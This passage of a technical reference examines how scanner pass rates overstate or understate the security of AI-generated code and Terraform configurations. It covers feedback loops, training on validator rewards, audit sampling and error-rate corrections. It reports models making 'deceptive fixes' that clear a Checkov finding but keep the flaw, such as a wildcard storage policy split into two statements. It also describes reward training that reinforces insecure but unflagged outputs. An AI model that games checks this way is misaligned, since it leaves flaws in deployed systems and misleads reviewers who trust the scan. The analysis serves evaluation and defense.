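| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Most of the benefit came from the first round of feedback. Opus fixed 17 files on the first attempt, 28 more on the second and one on the third. Sonnet's repair of the launch configuration is typical: the first attempt failed, and the second added the missing encryption after Sonnet received Checkov's output.

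Feedback occasionally made results worse. Sonnet repaired three files with the plain prompt but failed on them in the loop. Both Claude models repaired all 20 Kubernetes files with every method, while Maverick's repair rate rose from 45 percent with the plain prompt to 100 percent with the loop.

Chauhan concludes that verification matters more than the strength of the model. Maverick with the loop (70 percent) beat Opus without it (46 percent), and each verified fix cost about a twelfth as much over the whole benchmark. With the plain prompt, Opus was hardly better than Sonnet. On these figures, a company choosing between a more expensive model and a feedback loop should build the loop.

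In the same figures, Opus leads the other two models by more than 20 points once the loop exists, so the choice of model also matters a good deal. The plain prompt is a weak baseline because it didn't include the rule the repair had to satisfy, so a model that fixed a different, real problem in the file scored nothing. The models did even worse with the structured prompt, which did include the rule, perhaps because they had to fit an entire file into a JSON field. The jump from 46 to 92 percent therefore combines the effect of feedback with the effect of knowing which rule to satisfy.

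The more serious limit is that Checkov both guided the repairs and scored them, using test files from its own test suite. A verified fix is a file that Checkov no longer flags, so the score corresponds to the "unflagged" columns in the RiskyPy table, where weak models gained as well as strong ones. Only the strongest model gained in the "secure" columns. Chauhan's argument that verification matters more than model strength could fail in the same way if an independent oracle scored the repairs.

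How much this matters depends on the rule. If a rule requires an encrypted disk and the repair adds `encrypted = true`, satisfying the rule is nearly the same as removing the weakness. Missing encryption was also the easiest class to fix, with 97 percent verified fixes across the three models. Access rules are easier to satisfy without removing the weakness, because a model can rearrange permissions in many ways without reducing them.

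### Pleasing two scanners at once

Vargas and colleagues gave models a single round of feedback from two scanners. After the first round of their Terraform experiment, each model received the raw Checkov and Trivy output for its own files and wrote them again. Converted into numbers of files, the results for four of the seven models are:

| Model | Valid files | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|
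| GPT-5.4 | 435 → 355 | 77 → 218 | 2 → 10 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 397 → 171 | 2 → 72 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 410 → 346 | 233 → 172 | 35 → 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 401 → 341 | 172 → 133 | 2 → 34 |

Some of the published pass rates overstate the improvement from revision because they count only files that are still valid. WizardCoder's Trivy pass rate rises from 0.5 to 42.1 percent, but more than half of its files became invalid between the two rounds. The 72 files that pass are 18 percent of the original 397. GPT-5.4's improvement shrinks less on this measure, with about 50 percent of its original files passing.

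Claude's and Gemini's files passed Trivy less often after the revision. The researchers attribute this to the files that had already passed both scanners, which needed no revision and are missing from the second count. That can't explain Gemini's drop, because only two of its files had passed Checkov. At least 170 of its files that had passed Trivy went into the revision, and 133 files passed afterwards. Some files presumably became invalid. Others may have acquired new Trivy findings when the model added the logs and copies that Checkov requires. As in Chauhan's study, the same scanners were used for feedback and scoring, so even GPT-5.4's gain measures compliance with the scanners' rules.

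### Repairs that clear the finding and keep the flaw

Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, tried to look behind the scanner's verdict. They had three models repair 96 Terraform modules each, of which 68 came from public repositories and 28 contained a fault that the researchers had planted. Each model had one attempt and received the file, the Checkov finding and a request for a minimal patch. The repairs then went through five layers of checks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the results were:

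| Layer | Repairs that passed (of 96) |
|---|---|
| The targeted finding is gone | 80 (83.3%) |
| Checkov has no findings at all | 10 (10.4%) |
| `terraform validate` succeeds | 87 (90.6%) |
| `terraform plan` succeeds | 38 (39.6%) |
| The new plan can be compared with the old one | 37 (38.5%) |

A pipeline that checks only the targeted finding would accept 80 repairs, more than twice the number that produce a deployment plan. The low figures also have causes unrelated to the quality of the repairs. The prompt told the models to leave other problems alone, so a file that started with several findings would usually keep some. Many of the public modules couldn't produce a plan in the test environment even before the repair, because they depend on things missing there. When the researchers supplied substitutes, the number of public modules whose plans they could compare rose from 14 to 45.

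People then examined the repairs that had reached the last layer. Alsaid and colleagues call a repair a "deceptive fix" if the finding is gone and the file still validates and produces a plan, but the unsafe condition the rule is meant to detect remains. This is the same thing as a silenced finding. The word "deceptive" suggests intent, but the definition covers only the result, and the researchers had no record of the models' reasoning.

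One of their examples involves a storage policy. Adapted to the invoice application, the original statement allows every storage action on everything in the account:

```json
{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*"}
```

The repair splits it in two:

```json
{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
 "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices/*"},
{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*"}
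```

The second statement still grants everything, despite the apparent restriction in the first, because AWS adds up what the statements allow. The researchers report that the scanner no longer flagged the wildcard in its new position. Comparing the permissions themselves, as Zelkova does, would show that they had not changed.

The reviewers examined 14 of Gemini's repairs to public modules and found that 10 (71 percent) were of this kind. The counts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 9 and 8 of 14. None of Gemini's 23 repairs to planted faults was of this kind, and neither was any of its repairs to the 31 other public modules that became testable with substitutes. Including those 31 lowers Gemini's rate for public modules to 22 percent (10 of 45).

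Even the lower rate is doubtful. Nine of the ten cases concern the rule CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a check for wildcards in access policies, but which Vargas and colleagues describe as requiring a network to log its connections. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* supports the second reading, since it gives a rule with the matching number, APPSEC2_AWS_11, for missing connection logs. If that reading is right, rearranging an access policy can't have cleared these nine findings. Alsaid and colleagues also state that all ten repairs passed every layer, although nine of them introduced new Checkov findings and so can't have passed the full scan. The storage policy illustrates well how a finding can disappear, but the study is weak evidence of how often this happens.

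Its suggestion about prompts is still worth testing. The models received the text of the finding but not the purpose of the rule. If the prompt also stated that purpose, for instance that no statement may give anyone access to all resources, the rearranged policy would clearly violate the instructions. The researchers haven't yet tested such a prompt.

### Training on the validator's verdict

In a revision loop, the validator influences one output at a time. A developer can also use its verdicts as a reward during training, which changes what the model writes from then on. TerraFormer, a 2026 system for writing Terraform, does this with a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same request, a program scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

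Suppose a model writes eight versions of the invoice bucket's configuration. The validator flags three of them. Of the other five, two are secure and three are insecure. If an unflagged version gets a reward of 1 and a flagged version gets 0, the average reward is 5/8, and training reinforces all five unflagged versions equally, including the three insecure ones.

According to Chauhan, a TerraFormer model with 14 billion parameters outperformed models 50 times its size on correctness and security compliance. Vargas and colleagues call the security gains partial and list Checkov as the scanner. Compliance with a scanner's policies is the kind of measure that rose in all 12 RiskyPy comparisons, so these gains don't show whether the trained model's configurations are harder to attack.

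Silenced findings would be harder to notice after training than after a revision loop. A loop leaves a record of the first version and its finding, so a reviewer can check whether the revision removed the flaw, but a trained model may write the insecure, unflagged version straight away. Alsaid and colleagues suspect that ordinary training already has a mild form of this effect, because public repositories contain many files that people edited just to satisfy Checkov. They didn't test this hypothesis.

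A second scanner would be a poor test of the trained model if it shares rules with the scanner used in training. Lunghi and colleagues found that guidance from Semgrep also reduced Bandit's findings, but they regard this as weak evidence of real improvement because the two scanners share rules. A better test would use a check that played no part in the reward, such as running an exploit against generated code or analyzing the permissions that a generated access policy grants.

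Alsaid and colleagues propose changing the training data as well, by pairing repairs that remove the unsafe condition with repairs that only clear the finding. A model could then learn to prefer the first kind. Someone would have to tell the two kinds apart to build these pairs, because the validator passes both.

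## How far can a pass rate overstate safety, and how can it be corrected?

A pass rate counts every missed flaw as a success and every false alarm as a failure. Its error is therefore the difference between the two:

```
pass rate − secure share = (misses − false alarms) / all outputs
```

In the first invented example, the validator passed 12 insecure files and failed 8 secure ones, so the pass rate was 84 percent although only 80 percent of the files were secure. Published scores usually don't include either count.

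### Veracode's score for October 2026

Veracode (2026), a company that sells code scanning, reported in October that 18 language models had an average "security pass rate" of 62 percent, up from 56 percent in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73 percent, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite came last at 44 percent.

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the test behind these scores. A model receives an unfinished function and a comment that says what the function should do. There are 80 such tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses:

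- SQL injection (CWE-89)
- weak cryptography (CWE-327)
- cross-site scripting or XSS (CWE-80), where a page displays a visitor's text in a way that lets it run as code in someone else's browser
- log injection (CWE-117), where a visitor's text creates false entries in a program's log

Each function can be completed securely or insecurely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own static analysis tool then scans the result.

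Veracode's 62 percent pass rate is the share of completions in which its scanner found nothing. The method didn't include attacking the code or testing whether the functions work, and Veracode's releases don't include the scanner's recall or false positive rate on these tasks. The column next to the security scores measures syntax, although Veracode's co-founder Chris Wysopal praises the models' "near-perfect functionality". A function that always returns an empty page would have perfect syntax and no XSS even if it didn't do what it was meant to do.

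Veracode's October pass rates for individual weaknesses don't fit the 18 models' average of 62 percent. The rates are 87 percent for cryptography, 84 percent for SQL injection, 18 percent for XSS and 13 percent for log injection. If each weakness had the same number of tasks, these would average 50.5 percent. Even if the 18 models had passed every cryptography and SQL injection task, they would have needed to average 24 percent on XSS and log injection to reach 62 percent, which is higher than the published rate for either. Unless Veracode changed the mix of tasks, the breakdown must cover a different group of models.

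That makes it hard to check Veracode's claim that XSS was the main cause of the improvement. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the XSS pass rate at 15 percent in July, so it rose by three points, which adds less than one point to an average over four weaknesses. All four changes together add just over one point, while the headline score rose by six. The list of models also changed, growing from 11 in July to 18 in October. Qwen 3.7-Max scored 50 percent both times. The newer models may well write safer code, but the figures don't show which weaknesses they avoid more often.

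A single model's score is also imprecise. With one attempt at each of 80 tasks, 73 percent means about 58 passes, and the previous record of 68 percent means about 54. The 95 percent confidence interval for 58 passes, roughly the range of true pass rates consistent with that result, runs from 62 to 81 percent, so a lead of four tasks could be luck. Scores for individual languages are even less certain because they rest on fewer tasks. In Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn't a Uniformly Safer Model*, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 15 points above GPT-5.5 in Python but only two points above it overall. With 20 Python tasks, that 15-point gap is a difference of three tasks.

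Wysopal argues that a model with a 60 percent pass rate plus Veracode's scanning is "more accurate" than a 73 percent model with no verification. The benchmark can't test this because it uses Veracode's scanner to decide which outputs are insecure. The scanner therefore catches every insecure output by definition, and any flaw it misses counts as secure code. The same problem arises when researchers score revised code with the validator that guided the revision. Scanning may still be worthwhile, but only an independent oracle could show how much it improves security.

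### Choices that move a score

The average pass rate in Veracode's test depends heavily on which weaknesses are included. It would be 85.5 percent if the test covered only SQL injection and cryptography, and 15.5 percent if it covered only XSS and log injection. The test doesn't cover missing authorization or resource exhaustion, the two most common types of flaw that Theori found in its 28 applications.

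The choice of tasks matters as much. Veracode designed its tasks to have "known potential for security vulnerabilities", according to its *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks*. The 38 percent failure rate therefore applies to those tasks, not to all generated code. If only one function in ten had that potential, and the scanner flagged nothing else, it would flag 3.8 percent of functions. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* nevertheless reports the figure as a general "vulnerability rate".

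Selection is hard to avoid even with real vulnerabilities. Yu and colleagues started with 1,236 records of known vulnerabilities and kept 144. They excluded fixes that changed more than ten files, and later dropped many candidates because the old code no longer built or the attack didn't work. These practical decisions favour flaws in one small region of code. A validator's recall on such flaws may be higher than on flaws spread across a project.

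Prompts can also call for what the validator flags, as many did in Shaw's benchmark. Those prompts accounted for 73 percent of the findings on simple tasks but only 19 percent on complex ones.

Which model looks safer can depend on whether you count passing files or findings. Suppose one model writes 100 files, of which 10 have five findings each, while another writes 100 files, of which 30 have one finding each. The first model has the better pass rate (90 percent against 70), but the second has fewer findings (30 against 50). The number of findings also depends on how many validators' reports are added together. Shaw's 38,803 findings are the sum of three scanners' reports, so a single unencrypted disk can count three times.

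A few extreme files can raise a mean enough to reverse a comparison. On complex tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's files had a mean of 5.66 findings per resource, about twice the mean of 2.66 for the human templates. But Sonnet's median, the value for the middle file, was 0.49, about half the human median of 1.00. Neither comparison is fair, because the generated files were about ten times as large as the human ones.

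### Whether broken code counts as secure

Broken code can look secure, like a page that refuses every request. The results of Yu and colleagues show how large the effect can be. When the models saw only the file they had to complete, 43.1 percent of their programs didn't work, 44.3 percent worked but were exploitable, and 12.6 percent worked and resisted the exploit. These outputs can produce three different security scores:

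| Treatment of broken programs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as secure | 55.7% |
| Leave them out | 22.1% |
| Count them as failures | 12.6% |

Counting broken programs as secure can even reverse a comparison. In another condition, the models also saw definitions that the file imports from elsewhere in the project. The share of exploitable programs fell from 44.3 to 40.3 percent, so a score that counted broken programs as secure would have risen by four points. But the share of working programs fell by 4.8 points, and the share that worked and resisted the exploit fell from 12.6 to 11.8 percent. This last drop is small enough to be chance, but even if it is, the four-point gain would not reflect an increase in usable, secure programs.

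A general reminder to write secure code had a more mixed effect. It lowered the exploitable share by 3.1 percentage points, of which 1.3 came from programs that worked and resisted the exploit. The other 1.8 came from programs that no longer worked, some of which rejected harmless input.

Excluding broken programs is a reasonable way to judge a validator, as in the studies described earlier, but it can distort comparisons between models. A weak model may solve only the easy tasks and be scored only on those, while a stronger model is also scored on hard tasks, where it has more chances to make a security mistake. Reporting the separate shares of broken, exploitable and secure programs is clearer.

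This works only if the functional tests reject useless code. Yu and colleagues checked theirs by submitting, for each task, a version of the code that refuses every request. The tests rejected all 145 versions, but only after the researchers had strengthened the tests for six tasks. Configurations need a similar precaution. Shaw discarded every response that the model's length limit had cut off, because an incomplete template can still parse and has fewer resources to flag.

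### A correction for known error rates

If someone knows a validator's recall and false positive rate, simple algebra can recover the true share of insecure outputs. With b, r and f as the base rate, recall and false positive rate, as before, the share p that the validator flags is:

```
p = b × r + (1 − b) × f
```

Solving for b gives:

```
b = (p − f) / (r − f)
```

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, where the share of people who test positive also differs from the share who are ill.

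In the study by Yu and colleagues, the validators flagged 52.0 percent of the working programs, with a recall of 60.0 percent and a false positive rate of 27.0 percent:

```
b = (0.520 − 0.270) / (0.600 − 0.270) = 0.76
```

The correction lowers the pass rate from 48 percent to 24 percent, which is the share of programs that resisted the exploit. This only illustrates the formula, because the two error rates come from the same programs as that share, so the corrected figure has to match it.

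In practice, a team would take the error rates from somewhere else. Suppose it used the rates for the original vulnerable and repaired code, where recall was 83 percent and the false positive rate was 13 percent. The formula would then give a base rate of 56 percent for the generated programs instead of 76 percent, even though the queries and tasks were the same and only the author of the code had changed.

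Borrowed error rates can do worse than that. Suppose someone tried to correct Veracode's 38 percent flagged rate with the rates from other studies in this reference:

| Source of the error rates | Recall | False positive rate | Implied insecure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, generated code | 60% | 27% | 33% |
| Yu and colleagues, original and repaired code | 83% | 13% | 36% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari, Semgrep | 54% | 32% | 28% |
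| Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL | 34% | 11% | 117% |

None of these rates is for Veracode's scanner. The last result is impossible and so clearly wrong, but the other three look plausible and may be just as wrong. Those three all imply that Veracode's 62 percent is too low, so a correction can raise a figure as well as lower it.

Error rates also differ between models, as Lunghi and colleagues found for recall on RiskyPy.

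The formula becomes unstable when recall is close to the false positive rate, because it divides by the difference between them. DeepSeek's SecEvalPlus programs are an extreme case. On these, the validators had a recall of 4.2 percent and a false positive rate of 2.3 percent. They flagged 12 of 347 programs, and the formula gives the correct base rate of 62 percent. It would have given 47 percent if they had flagged 11 programs, and 77 percent if they had flagged 13.

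When recall equals the false positive rate, the formula divides by zero. The validator then flags secure and insecure outputs equally often, so the share it flags doesn't depend on how many are insecure. On BaxBench, recall (32.4 percent) was even lower than the false positive rate (35.7 percent). With those rates, the formula gives impossible results for the share of insecure applications in a new batch: about 170 percent if the validators flag 30 percent of the batch, and about −130 percent if they flag 40 percent.

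### Auditing both piles

A more reliable method is to take a random sample of the flagged outputs and another of the passed outputs, have someone determine which ones are dangerous, and scale up the results. The team then doesn't need error rates measured elsewhere.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs and the validator flags 300 of them, so the pass rate is 97 percent. Auditors examine 100 flagged outputs and find 40 dangerous ones. They also examine 300 passed outputs and find 12. The estimates are:

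| | Outputs | Audited | Dangerous in the sample | Estimated dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 120 |
| Passed | 9,700 | 300 | 12 (4%) | 388 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 52 | 508 |

About 5.1 percent of the outputs are dangerous. The validator flagged 120 of the 508 dangerous outputs, or 24 percent, so a gate that blocks every flagged output would still let about 388 through.

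Most teams already check some flagged outputs, because developers have to deal with the findings. If this team checked only those, it would know that 40 percent of the flags were correct and that the validator had stopped about 120 dangerous outputs, but not that three times as many had passed.

The flagged and passed outputs also need separate calculations, because the auditors checked a third of the flagged outputs but only about 3 percent of the passed ones. Pooling the two samples in the table gives 52 dangerous outputs out of 400, or 13 percent, which is far too high for the whole batch.

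The samples are small, so the estimates need confidence intervals. For 12 dangerous outputs among 300, the 95 percent interval is 2.3 to 6.9 percent (by Wilson's method, which also works for small shares), or about 220 to 670 when scaled up to 9,700 outputs. For the flagged outputs, the interval is 31 to 50 percent, or about 93 to 149 outputs. The total number of dangerous outputs could plausibly be from about 340 to 790, and the recall from about 15 to 35 percent.

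That range is wide, but it already rules out a recall of 80 percent. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the passed outputs, so further audits should focus on them. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many audits, or about 1,200 passed outputs instead of 300.

Auditors' mistakes also matter most in the passed pile. Each dangerous output in that sample stands for about 32 in the full pile. An auditor who wrongly condemned 4 percent of harmless outputs would report about 12 dangerous ones in a sample of 300 that contained none. This is a realistic concern, since two experienced engineers disagreed on a third of the programs in one of the studies above. A second person should therefore check every output that the first auditor calls dangerous, preferably with a working exploit in a copy of the real deployment. Dangerous outputs that the first auditor missed are harder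 to find, but a second auditor can examine some of the outputs that the first one cleared.

The samples must be random. If auditors choose files that look suspicious, they will find more flaws to fix, but their estimate of the flaw rate will be too high. If they skip long or complicated files, the estimate will probably be too low. A team whose outputs vary a lot can divide the passed files further, for example into public web pages and internal scripts, and draw a random sample from each group.

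An audit also gives the team error rates for its own model and tasks. Here the recall is 24 percent, and the false positive rate is 180 out of 9,492, or 1.9 percent. If the validator flags 4 percent of the outputs next month, the formula gives a base rate of about 9.7 percent, almost double the present one. But the extra flags could also come from a new kind of harmless code that triggers an old rule, so the team would need another audit to confirm the estimate.

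### When the audit finds nothing

Suppose the auditors had found no dangerous outputs among the 300 that passed. The best single estimate would then be zero, but a sample can easily miss something rare. If 1 percent of the passed outputs were dangerous, the chance that a random sample of 300 would contain none is:

```
0.99^300 ≈ 0.05
```

By the rule of three, if an audit of n outputs finds no insecure ones, the 95 percent upper limit for the true rate of insecure outputs is about 3/n. For an audit of 300 outputs, that limit is 1 percent, because a true rate above 1 percent would produce a clean audit less than 5 percent of the time.

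For 300 audits the limit is 1 percent, which would be 97 dangerous outputs among 9,700, nearly as many as the validator caught. For 30 audits the limit is 10 percent, so checking a few dozen files provides little reassurance. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 passed outputs is dangerous, the team would need about 3,000 audits that find no dangerous outputs.

For rare but very harmful flaws, this soon becomes too expensive. The team can then audit more heavily where a flaw would do the most damage, such as in code that handles logins or payments, and accept a looser limit for the rest.

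### When a pass rate is too low

A pass rate understates safety whenever false alarms outnumber misses. This happened on RiskyPy, where Semgrep and Bandit passed only 10 percent of DeepSeek's working programs, although the judge rated 55 percent of them secure.

With the recall and false positive rate that Yu and colleagues measured, misses outnumber false alarms when more than about 40 percent of the programs are insecure, so the pass rate overstates safety. Below that point, false alarms are more common and the pass rate understates it. If only 10 percent of the programs were insecure, for example, the pass rate would be 70 percent although 90 percent were secure. As a model improves, its pass rate on the same validator can therefore go from overstating the model's safety to understating it.

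Rules that don't concern exploitable flaws, such as Checkov's requirement for a second copy of each bucket, also lower the score. Log injection may be a similar case in Veracode's score. If a company's logging system removes line breaks from every entry, a visitor can't use them to forge one, but a scanner that checks only the function can't detect this protection. Without log injection, the average of Veracode's published pass rates for each weakness would rise from 50.5 to 63 percent.

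Test conditions can also be harsher than normal use. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) notes that the company tested raw models, without the extra tools, guardrails or human review that a project might have. A coding agent that runs a scanner and fixes the problems found could produce safer code than the same model did in the test.
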